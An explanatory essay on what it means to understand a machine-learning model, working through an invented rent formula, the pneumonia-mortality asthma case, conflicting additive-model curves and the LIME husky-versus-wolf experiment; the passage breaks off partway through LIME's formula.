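# What it means to understand a machine-learning model

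## What there is to understand, and what counts as understanding it

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing down the rule that turns an input into an output. The programmer chooses a general form for the rule and supplies examples, and an optimisation procedure sets the numbers that complete the rule. The resulting trained system is called a model, and it might take a photograph of a mole as input and give a diagnosis as output. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, list diagnosing skin cancer, searching for exoplanets and playing Go among the successes of such models.

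Nobody wrote the rule that a model follows, so its owner can find that it works well and still have little idea what the rule is. A branch of computer science called "interpretable machine learning" or "explainable AI" tries to remedy this, and its researchers often describe their aim as understanding the model. They may mean predicting the model's decisions, saying how its inputs affect its outputs, describing the steps inside it, or using it to learn something about, say, skin cancer. A person can have some of these abilities without the others, and can easily mistake any of them for knowledge of the training examples. To tell them apart, we need to specify what the person is trying to understand and what they must be able to do.

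### One model and five things to understand

Most of the debate concerns supervised learning, in which the examples come with the correct answers. Räz (2024) describes the process in *ML interpretability*. The developer starts with a sample of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is the correct output. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the correct output. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, to make the loss small, producing a function f with f(xᵢ) close to yᵢ. The developer then tests f on pairs not used in training. If f does well on those too, it generalises.

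Take an invented case. An estate agent collects 500 listings of flats to let in one city and notes for each the floor area in square metres, the distance from the centre in kilometres, the number of rooms and the monthly rent in euros. Area, distance and rooms are the input features, the measured properties that go into the model, and the rent is the output. The agent chooses a linear form: multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The training procedure looks for weights that keep the squared errors small, but it also adds a charge that grows with the size of each weight, so that a weight which buys almost no accuracy ends at exactly zero. Training finishes with

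rent = 200 + 12 × area − 30 × distance + 0 × rooms

and for a two-room flat of 50 square metres, 4 kilometres out, the model returns 200 + 600 − 120 = 680 euros.

The number of rooms matters in the data but not in the learned function. In the data, meaning the 500 listings, flats with more rooms have higher asking rents, mostly because they are larger. In the learned function, the complete mapping from inputs to outputs, changing two rooms to three leaves the output at 680. The difference comes from the training procedure. Area and rooms carry much the same information, but area carries it a little better, and the procedure's penalty on weights favored dropping rooms altogether. Another procedure, run on the same listings, might have split the weight between them.

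The mechanism is the set of internal steps and parts by which a model computes its learned function. Two programs can compute the same function by different steps. One program multiplies area by 12 and distance by −30, then adds the two results and 200. Another first subtracts 2.5 square metres from the area for every kilometre from the centre, then multiplies the result by 12 and adds 200. For the flat above, the second program computes 40 × 12 + 200, which is again 680, and the two programs agree on every other flat. Someone who knows the formula therefore knows the learned function but cannot tell from it which program is running.

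The last thing to understand is the target phenomenon, the part of the world the data came from, which here is the city's rental market. Suppose a landlord wants to know whether turning two rooms into three with a partition wall would raise the rent. The formula can't answer this because it describes only the model's outputs, and the listings can't because they record flats as they stood, not the results of an experiment in adding walls. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) write in *Interpretable machine learning* that interpretable machine learning usually describes non-causal relationships, which may suggest causes, but that establishing those causes takes further work and ultimately experiments.

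### Understanding as an ability

A developer can print out every weight of a neural network, a model that passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and still understand very little about it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, observes that developers typically have the weights of their systems and are often the first to ask for further explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that a network's output has an explanation in the ordinary scientific sense however complex the network is, and that added complexity only makes the explanation harder to understand. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, denies that a description of the weights can provide such an explanation, because an explanation by laws needs something general and the description is a long list of particular facts about one artefact. Neither view implies that a person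 who has all the weights understands the network.

Understanding a model involves being able to identify the information that bears on a question, extract it, and use it. The developer with the printout has identified the right place to look but can't extract the information. An auditor who studies the listings to answer a question about the rent model may extract a great deal of information, but all of it is about the wrong thing. A tenant may have the formula but be unable to use it because they can't work with formulas.

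Abilities belong to people, so a model can be clear to one person and opaque to another. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik interprets these as the things the agent can cite to explain what the system does. An engineer might cite weights, while someone else might cite incomes or addresses.

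Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, would test whether a person has the ability by asking what-if questions. They take understanding to consist in being able to draw correct inferences about what would happen if things were different, which philosophers call counterfactual inferences. They distinguish this from knowing what regularly happens. An onlooker who has noticed only that the rent model's outputs go up with the number of rooms could guess them decently for ordinary flats, because ordinary flats with more rooms are larger. As long as new inputs resembled the old ones, the onlooker would score fairly well on simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. But the onlooker would guess wrong if asked what the model would return for the same flat with one more room and no more floor space.

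The test is public, so nobody has to look into the onlooker's mind, and the onlooker's confidence is not evidence of understanding. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski insist on separating understanding from the sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped something. They cite psychological work in which people overestimated how detailed, coherent and deep their understanding was, and they regard this illusion as a constant danger for anyone who works with models.

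Being able to run a model is not enough to understand it completely, even though anyone with access can answer a what-if question about its outputs by changing the input and running it. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski welcome the use of such aids, since they treat the modeller and the model together as what understands. But they also remark, about simulation software, that a person who merely uses a simulation cannot infer what would happen if some part of it were different, or say in which conditions it applies. Similarly, running a neural network answers questions about its outputs one at a time, but does not answer questions about its mechanism or where it will fail.

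Räz draws a stricter test from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who wrote about the theories of physics. Lawler's *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility* quotes the version in de Regt's later book, where a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. Applied to models, the test separates the clerk from someone who has seen the shape of the rent formula. That person can say, without arithmetic, that outputs rise with area and fall with distance, that each extra square metre adds the same amount everywhere in the city, and that this holds for every flat, however small or remote. A picture often helps, because when two features matter, the learned function is a tilted plane.

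One of Lawler's objections is that De Regt presents the criterion only as sufficient for intelligibility. Passing the test therefore counts in a person's favour, but failing it proves nothing, since the theory may be intelligible in some other way. Lawler also thinks that foreseeing a theory's consequences is a sign of grasping it and should not be confused with the grasp itself. This second objection matters little for examining people on a machine-learning model, because an examiner has to rely on signs of understanding.

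In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed that behind the signs of understanding is a mental representation, which the person could modify in small ways to support useful inferences about the thing understood or useful action on it. What counts as useful depends on the context. In later work, Wilkenfeld added that better understanding goes with a more compact representation that yields more useful information, and gave the example of logic students who had memorised a proof of 20 or 30 steps. A student who forgot one step was lost, but Wilkenfeld could rebuild the proof from a few basic facts and rules. Similarly, one person might memorise the rent model's outputs for all 500 listings, while another remembers 200, 12 and −30. If the agent retrains the model and the weight on distance changes from −30 to −40, the second person only has to update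 one number, while the first has to memorise the outputs again.

Philosophers of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, have drawn on this literature to propose three signs of understanding in machines. The first is reliable and robust performance, which continues on new instances of the same task and extends to related tasks. The second is relevance, which means that the system represents the information that matters to the task and little else. The third is a well-structured representation, organised compactly enough that small disturbances do not ruin it. All three have rough counterparts in measurements on networks. For instance, reliability corresponds to low error on held-back data, and relevance to an internal representation that stays the same when something unimportant in an image changes. These philosophers treat the signs as evidence that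 further findings could overturn, and they leave aside whether understanding requires a mind.

A network that shows all three signs in recognising cats has, at most, some understanding of cats, which doesn't mean that anyone understands the network. The signs apply to people only if the task is answering questions about the network, rather than the network's own task. A researcher then shows reliability by predicting the network's outputs on fresh inputs, and robustness by answering a different sort of question, such as what the network would do with one of its parts removed. Relevance means leaving out details of the network that don't affect the answer, and structure means having an account that still holds after a small change to the network.

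### Degrees, and truth to the object

All of these abilities come in degrees. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski measure how much a person understands by the number and precision of the correct what-if inferences they can make. Räz also treats understanding as a matter of degree, and notes that linear models, usually the standard example of an interpretable model, become harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows. The rent formula is easy to grasp with three features, but if it had ten thousand, a person might understand how linear models work in general and still have no overall picture of this one.

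People's understanding of a model may not fit on a single scale. An engineer who knows which of the two rent programs is running, and can predict the effect of a fault in its first step, may know less about its outputs for the outer suburbs than an agent who has used the model for years. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski concede that some gains in understanding are more valuable than others, and say we should seek those that concern what is theoretically or practically important. So a claim that one person understands a model better than another is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of question that person can answer better.

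Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be true to its object, or "factive". Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that it does, and that understanding requires drawing correct inferences. de Regt (2015) identifies understanding with skill in using theories. His crucial condition is that the theory be intelligible, so idealised or even fictional theories can provide understanding. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, include truth and accurate representation among the conditions for ideal understanding, but allow for lesser degrees of understanding.

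The dispute matters in practice in machine learning because researchers often explain a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. If understanding allows no falsehood, these simpler models cannot provide it, so Páez asks only that they be "true enough". Kuorikoski and Ylikoski reach a similar view from the other side of the dispute, allowing that a representation may be false as a whole and still give true answers to particular questions. For example, someone who remembers the weight on area as "about ten" has a false belief about the rent model, but can still use it to tell which of two flats at the same distance gets the higher output, though not whether the output for a given flat passes 700 euros.

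How faithful an account must be therefore depends on the questions it is used to answer, and it must be true of the object it describes. A person can perfectly understand a model that is wrong about the world. If having more rooms does raise rents in the city, the rent model has missed something, but a person who reports that its outputs ignore rooms has still described the model correctly.

### One output or all of them

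A person may want to understand a model's behavior over all its inputs or only on one. *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning*, written for environmental researchers, gives the usual definitions, in which global explanations describe how a model behaves on average across a dataset and local explanations clarify why it made a specific prediction. Páez distinguishes the two slightly differently, by what needs explaining. A local explanation is of a single prediction, and a global explanation is of the whole function that the trained model computes.

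An average effect can hide how a model's behaviour varies across its inputs. A second rent model might add 20 euros per square metre in the centre and 4 in the suburbs. With equal numbers of flats in each, the average effect would be 12 euros, which is not the effect for any flat. A global understanding, meaning a grasp of how the model behaves over all its inputs, would have to include this split. A local explanation of one central flat would correctly give 20 euros but would mislead anyone who applied it to the suburbs. This problem disappears only for linear models, where, as Räz points out, the same change in an input always makes the same change in the output, so the local shape of the function is also its global shape.

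### Understanding of a model, and understanding with it

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski use a model that involves no machine learning to distinguish understanding a model from understanding with one. The economist Thomas Schelling represented a city as a checkerboard with two kinds of agents and some empty squares. An agent who dislikes the make-up of its neighbourhood moves to a random empty square. Even if the agents want only to avoid being a small minority, say less than a third of their neighbours, their moves set off further moves until the board is highly segregated.

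Someone who has played with the checkerboard for long enough understands the model, such as how the outcome changes with the agents' preferences or the size of the neighbourhood they look at. That is not enough to understand segregation in Chicago or Detroit. The board leaves out differences in income, discrimination by institutions and the location of jobs, and working out how much of a real city's segregation comes from moves like those on the board requires knowledge from outside the model. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski warn that skill in handling the model is easy to mistake for insight into what it represents. They conclude that understanding a model is necessary but not sufficient for using it to understand the world.

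It is especially easy to mistake understanding a trained model for understanding the thing it models, because the model is built from data about that thing. But the rent model gives rooms a weight of zero because the agent chose to penalize weights, and that zero corresponds to nothing in the rental market. Whether one even needs to understand the model to understand the phenomenon is disputed. Emily Sullivan argues that the real obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting what a model has learned to the target phenomenon.

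### What, how and why

Zednik sorts the questions people ask about a model using the levels of analysis that David Marr distinguished to explain vision and other cognitive capacities. The running example is a system that takes a loan applicant's income, date of birth and home address and returns a number for the risk to the bank. A what-question asks what the system does, and the answer specifies which risk value it returns for any combination of inputs. A how-question asks how the system gets from the inputs to that value. A why-question, in Zednik's sense, asks whether and how the system's behaviour corresponds to some regularity in its surroundings. For example, the system returns 0.794 because applicants with such incomes and addresses tend not to repay.

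Different people need different answers. A bank teller who enters the data only needs to know what the system does, including details such as whether a date of birth starts with the year or the day. The colleague who decides on the loan has to know that 0.794 represents a high risk, and a regulator has to know whether the system has come to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. Zednik counts both of these as why-questions. Engineers who want to change the system's behaviour need to know how it works. For several of these people, making a system transparent therefore means examining its environment, with hardly any attention to its internal workings.

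Of the five objects, what-questions concern the learned function and how-questions the mechanism. Why-questions connect the learned function to something outside the model, which Zednik allows to be either the environment that supplied the training examples or the environment in which people use the system. The two can differ, since the rent model may track a pattern in last year's listings that no longer holds in this year's market. Räz adds that nobody can judge how a model's behaviour relates to the world without already knowing something about that behaviour, so answering "why" requires at least part of an answer to "what".

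Kathleen Creel's 2020 paper on complex computational systems draws finer distinctions about a system's internals. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data. Räz treats understanding the learned function as a form of functional transparency. The fit is loose, because the two rent programs share a learned function but follow different algorithms.

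### A definition with two objects

Many researchers in interpretability call the meaning of the field's name unclear, and these distinctions show what is unsettled about it. Beisbart and Räz compare two definitions. For Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, interpretability aims to describe the internals of a system in a way that people can understand, so its object is the mechanism. Murdoch and colleagues instead describe it as extracting relevant knowledge. In their January 2019 preprint, this was knowledge about "domain relationships contained in data", but in the published version, which Beisbart and Räz quote, it concerns "relationships either contained in data or learned by the model".

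The published definition counts a relationship as an interpretation if it is contained in the data or learned by the model, and the two can differ. In the listings, rents go up with the number of rooms, but the model has learned a relationship in which rooms make no difference to the output. Both statements are interpretations under the definition, and without a label, a reader could easily mistake a statement about the listings for one about the model, or the reverse, or take either as a statement about the rental market.

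Murdoch and colleagues provide a way to keep the two apart. They distinguish predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the relationships in the data) from descriptive accuracy (how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned). Error can enter at either step, so an interpretation meant to inform someone about the data needs both kinds of accuracy. But having both does not remove the ambiguity. The rent model may predict unseen rents very well, and the formula describes the model without error, yet it would still be a mistake to conclude from the formula that rooms and rents are unrelated in the listings. Good predictions show that the model has found one combination of features that works. Other combinations may work as well, using relationships in the data that the formula leaves out.

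Later definitions are also broad. *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data*, a review for biologists, bases its own definition on the published wording. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) widens it further, to human-understandable insights into the data, the learned model or the model's output. This is a reasonable way to mark out a field of research, but it doesn't specify whether a particular person's insight is about the data, the model or the output.

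## A model that can be read in full: predicting deaths from pneumonia

The rent formula fits on one line, and anyone who can read it knows the whole learned function. People also use readable models for more serious work. In the 1990s, a group of American researchers trained several to estimate the risk that a patient admitted to hospital with pneumonia would die. In 2015, another group applied a newer method to data on the same patients. Both groups could see exactly how their models used asthma to estimate risk, but the pattern made no medical sense until someone who knew the hospitals explained it.

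### Three readable forms

Suppose a model takes a patient's age and breathing rate and returns the risk of death as a percentage. In the following invented example, the patient is 80 years old and breathes 30 times a minute.

A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

where the Xs are the input features, the ws are their weights and β is a constant. If β is −20 and the weights on age and breathing rate are 0.3 and 0.4, the patient's risk is −20 + 24 + 12 = 16 per cent. For a 20-year-old who breathes 20 times a minute, the same formula returns −6 per cent, which no risk can be.

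A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. In this example, the first question is whether the patient is over 65, and everyone else gets a risk of 3 per cent. For the older patients, the second question is whether they breathe more than 28 times a minute. Those who do get 22 per cent and the others get 10. Räz describes how a standard procedure grows such a tree from data. It tries each feature and each cut-off, keeps the split that fits the training examples best, and repeats the search within each of the two groups. Afterwards it prunes the branches that add too little accuracy to justify their complexity. The finished tree divides all possible inputs into regions R₁, R₂ and so on, with one constant prediction c for each, so that

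f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

where I equals 1 if the patient falls in the region and 0 otherwise. For the 80-year-old this gives 3 × 0 + 10 × 0 + 22 × 1 = 22 per cent.

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight of the linear model with a curve:

g(risk) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

Each curve can bend to fit the data, and a reader can view it as a graph with the feature along the bottom and its contribution up the side. The link function g keeps the risk between 0 and 100 per cent. For outcomes such as death or survival, it is usually the log odds, so a total score of s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If α is −2.2 and the curves contribute +0.2 at age 80 and +0.4 at 30 breaths a minute, the patient's score is −1.6 and the risk is about 17 per cent. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight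 line.

One way to train a GAM is to fit one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, cycling through the curves until they stop changing. The curve for age therefore shows what age contributes after the other features are accounted for, so it can change if the developer adds or removes a feature.

The three forms differ in how much a person can learn about the whole function by studying it near one patient. The linear model behaves like the rent formula, so an extra year adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk at any age. In the tree, an extra year at age 80 changes nothing, but for a patient of 65 who breathes 30 times a minute it raises the risk from 3 to 22 per cent. Räz concludes that people can infer global behaviour from local behaviour in linear models but not in trees. People can understand a linear model from the bottom up, by changing one input a little, but they have to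 understand a tree from the top down, starting with how it divides the inputs.

A GAM allows part of this inference. The slope of the age curve at 30 can't be inferred from its slope at 80, but the slope at 80 is the same for every breathing rate, because the model adds the contributions together. This holds for the score but not for the risk. An extra point raises the risk from 12 to 27 per cent if the score was −2, but only from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent if it was −5.

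### What makes a model harder to read

Räz looked for a mathematical property that would explain why people find both linear models and small trees readable, and found none. Linear functions are smooth and trees have jumps, so the only functions in both families are constants, which return the same output for every input.

He instead identifies four dimensions that affect how readable a model is. A model becomes harder to read as it uses more input features, as it gets larger (for instance, when a tree has more splits), as its response to a single feature becomes less linear, and as features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Deep neural networks are hard to read in all four respects.

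In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained additive models for two medical tasks. Their pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough that they would like to show a user every graph. Their second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000. For that model, they showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient, whose predicted probability of returning was 93 per cent, four of the six terms counted earlier hospital stays. (The amount one feature contributes to one output is called a feature attribution, and in an additive model anyone can read it off the curve.) The second model has the same form as the first, but it is so large that nobody is likely to hold it in mind as a whole.

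The dimensions also trade off against each other. A small tree may contain interactions between several features and still be easy to read, because each interaction is only a sequence of yes-or-no answers. A GAM excludes interactions but allows complicated curves. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, another method Räz examines, allow some interactions but build them from straight segments. He sees no principled way to combine the four dimensions into a single degree of interpretability. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, adds a similar qualification, calling GAMs highly interpretable "if they are adequately simple".

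### Whether interpretability means anything

If readable models have so little in common, the word "interpretable" may not have a definite meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean, and argued that they use the word for several distinct ideas.

Lipton separates three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable, in his strict sense, if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure, for example by being able to prove that training will settle on a unique solution. A linear model with thousands of features is still algorithmically transparent, but a person can't simulate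 it. A linear model whose features are elaborate combinations of the original measurements is no longer decomposable. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are interpretable in themselves. A deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

He also warns that weights can seem more meaningful than they are. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

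Krishnan (2020) goes further in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms and that people usually want it for some other purpose, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those ends, and researchers will overlook them if they treat interpretability as the problem to solve. Pedeferri's summary of the paper (2021) quotes her comparison with a person who is asked the reason for an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be a correct causal account and still not justify the answer.

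Räz agrees with Lipton that interpretability is not one thing, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. He compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods, yet it is comparatively easy to check whether a particular proof is acceptable. Similarly, one can state exactly what a person grasps in a linear model (a set of weights that apply everywhere) and in a tree (a division of the inputs and a value for each part). Räz replies that fragile weights affect what people can learn about the world with the model, but do not make a given learned function less clear.

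This is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, partly because Räz defines interpretability before using the word, as Lipton asks. It is a weaker answer to Krishnan. Räz says that interpretability can still be a goal in itself, but something can be well defined and still be worth having only as a means. Krishnan's argument is easier to judge in a case like the pneumonia project, where people had a definite goal and more than one way to pursue it.

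### The asthma rule

The project aimed to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia discharged from 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. The records held 46 features for each patient, including age, asthma and blood test results, and showed who had died in hospital. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Over the range they examined, the models' error rates were within 1 per cent of each other.

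One of the eight was a program that learned if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had described it in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One rule assigned a patient to the low-risk group if they were under 23 and the oxygen pressure in their blood was above 47.5. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1 per cent of the low-risk group to die. A set of rules that met this standard placed 35 per cent of the test patients in the group, so a hospital that followed it might have sent home about a third of the people it was admitting.

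Caruana and colleagues recount that, on one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the program also learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors about it. According to a conference abstract for the AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals probably admitted most asthmatic patients immediately, and many may have gone directly to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues state this more firmly and say the intensive treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

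The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Nobody could read the networks to see what they had learned about asthma. The team assumed the networks had learned the same pattern and decided they were too risky to use on patients.

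The team could have fixed the asthma problem without understanding the network, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the network had learned other patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

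This supports Krishnan's view that interpretability is a means to an end, since the team wanted to avoid harming patients. It also shows a limit to her advice to look for other means. Retraining without asthmatic patients works once somebody suspects asthma, and a similar fix would work for pregnancy, but reading the rules revealed a problem nobody had thought to look for.

### The same pattern in a newer model

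In the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on the same 14,199 patients, then added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. Readers can view each of these terms as a heat map. One shows that the score is highest for the youngest patients among those with cancer, but rises with age among those without cancer. The full model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that combines many trees and is hard to read. In this case, they did not have to give up accuracy to get a readable model.

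The graph for age is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. With a baseline of about −2.2 and no contribution from any other term, a 40-year-old has a risk of about 8 per cent and an 86-year-old about 14 per cent. The graph for asthma slopes down, so the new model, like the old rule, predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the score, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, receive earlier or more aggressive care. Other graphs reflect how the database codes its measurements. Cooper and colleagues note that it records a zero both when a measurement was normal and when nobody wrote it down. As a result, the graph for breathing rate appears to show a low risk for patients who are not breathing.

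### How treatment produces the pattern

The following invented figures show how asthma can be dangerous at every level of care and still go with fewer deaths overall.

| Care received | Without asthma: patients | Without asthma: deaths | With asthma: patients | With asthma: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ward | 9,000 | 1,080 (12%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Intensive care | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 900 | 72 (8%) |
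| All patients | 10,000 | 1,130 (11.3%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Asthmatic patients die more often than other patients both on the ordinary ward and in intensive care. But nine in ten asthmatic patients go to intensive care, compared with one in ten of the others, and the death rate there is far lower, so their overall death rate is lower. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A model that receives asthma as a feature but not the type of care can learn only from the overall death rates in the bottom row. In an additive model with no other features, having asthma would lower the score by about 0.23.

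Like the real database, the table covers only patients treated in hospital. Suppose that 15 per cent of patients without asthma and 35 per cent of those with it would die if treated at home. Deciding whom to admit depends on these figures, which no analysis of the hospital records could produce. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because their recorded risk was 9.2 per cent, their death rate would nearly quadruple.

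Ambrosino and colleagues had already stated the general problem in 1995. They wrote that a model trained on these data had learned to predict the risk of dying as an inpatient, and that using it to choose patients for home treatment assumed that low-risk patients would do no worse at home. They planned to check this assumption on data that included outpatients. The asthma rule revealed a particular group of patients who could die if doctors relied on it.

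Testing the model on held-back patients would not have exposed the problem, since the same hospitals had treated those patients in the same way. Setting the asthma score to zero might even make the model slightly worse at predicting deaths in hospital, while making it safer for deciding whom to admit. Lipton points out that using the model would also make its predictions less reliable. Asthmatic patients had a low risk because they received aggressive treatment, and they would receive less of it if doctors relied on the model.

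### What the readers knew

Caruana and colleagues could say how their model's output would change if a patient had asthma and nothing else differed. They could do the same for any other feature by reading its graphs and adding up the scores. They therefore understood the learned function by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test, which is whether someone can answer what-if questions about it. But studying the function for longer would not have revealed why asthma lowered the score, because the features describe patients around the time of admission and none records the treatment that followed.

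They needed to know how hospitals treat people with asthma to see that the function described patients who had received a particular kind of care. Asthma lowers the model's output, and if the doctors were right, asthmatic patients in the data did die less often. This does not mean that asthma protects people who have pneumonia, and the doctors believed the opposite.

The graph also can't confirm the doctors' explanation. In slides for a keynote, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If so, some may have arrived at an earlier stage of the illness, and part of their lower risk would not come from intensive care. The model would give asthma a negative score in either case. Separating the two explanations would require records of when patients fell ill and how hospitals treated them.

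A readable model makes it easy to act on such knowledge. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw its graph so that asthma raises the score. They centre every term on zero, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. But the expert has to choose the graph's new height, because the training data contain no information about asthmatic patients at home.

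### Equally accurate models with different curves

The curves are not guaranteed to be a reliable guide to the data either, although they have been so far. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained additive models with several algorithms on ten datasets, and found that models of nearly equal accuracy could have very different curves.

One of the datasets contains the criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. A model made of smooth curves gave race a strong effect, while a model built from small trees gave it almost none. Their AUCs were 0.743 and 0.745, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. At each step, the tree-based algorithm chose the feature that reduced the error most, so it could use features correlated with race instead of race itself, much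 as the rent model uses floor area instead of the number of rooms. Someone who read only the tree-based model might conclude that the data had no racial bias.

The choice of algorithm can also hide the kind of pattern that caused trouble with asthma. In data from intensive care units, Chang and colleagues found that the risk curve for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. They think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which lowers their risk. The dips appeared only in tree-based models. Another algorithm, which penalises jumps between neighbouring values, reached the same AUC of 0.834, but its curve was too flat to show them.

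But a dip in a curve does not prove a treatment effect. Chang and colleagues also generated artificial outcomes from known functions so they could compare each fitted curve with the true one. Even when the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based models produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225.

Chang and colleagues included the 14,199 pneumonia patients in both tests. On the real outcomes, smooth curves and a tree-based method close to that of Caruana and colleagues were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.852 and 0.853. On the artificial outcomes, Chang and colleagues scored how well each method recovered the true curves, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. They repeated this for five kinds of true curves and recorded each method's lowest score, which was 40 for the tree-based method and 3.6 for the smooth curves.

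In the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues also fitted smooth curves to the pneumonia data. These missed details that their own model showed and predicted less accurately, so they thought the extra detail was probably genuine. The smooth model of Chang and colleagues weakens that argument, because it predicts about as well without the trees that favour such detail. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which details are real. The tree-based method scored better on artificial data, which is some evidence in its favour but doesn't show that any particular bump is real.

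The age graph, for example, has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first, through changes in activity or health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They add that the second jump may be an artefact of the model, and propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. Without further evidence, the reader can see exactly what the model does at 86 but can't tell whether anything happens to patients at that age. This gap falls under what Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

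Curves can have detailed shapes where there are no data. In the pneumonia database, no patient has a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because rates in that range counted as normal and the database records normal values as zeros. The model's curve still continues through this gap. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) presents a newer additive model with pair terms that has the same problem. Its curves mostly follow sensible trends, but some bend sharply where there are no data to support the bend. A reader can describe such a bend exactly and predict its effect on the output, but would need to see how the data are distributed to know that no data support it.

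## Predicting a classifier's decisions: huskies and wolves

A person can work out the pneumonia model's output for any patient by reading its curves, but nobody can read a deep neural network this way. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help people predict a network's outputs without reading it, and some hold that a person who can predict them understands the network.

In a well-known test case, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photos through the early layers of Inception, a network Google had already trained to recognise objects, and trained a logistic regression on the output. On 60 more photos, the classifier returned "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the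 bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were on a photo of a wolf without snow and one of a husky with snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photos with explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, but probably not most of it.

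### How LIME explains one photo

The explanations came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model that approximates the classifier near a single input. For a photo, LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, with copies closer to the original counting more in the fit. LIME shows the user the patches with the largest positive weights in the linear model.

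Let f be the classifier, g the linear stand-in, z an altered copy, and z′ a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible in it. LIME looks for the g that minimises

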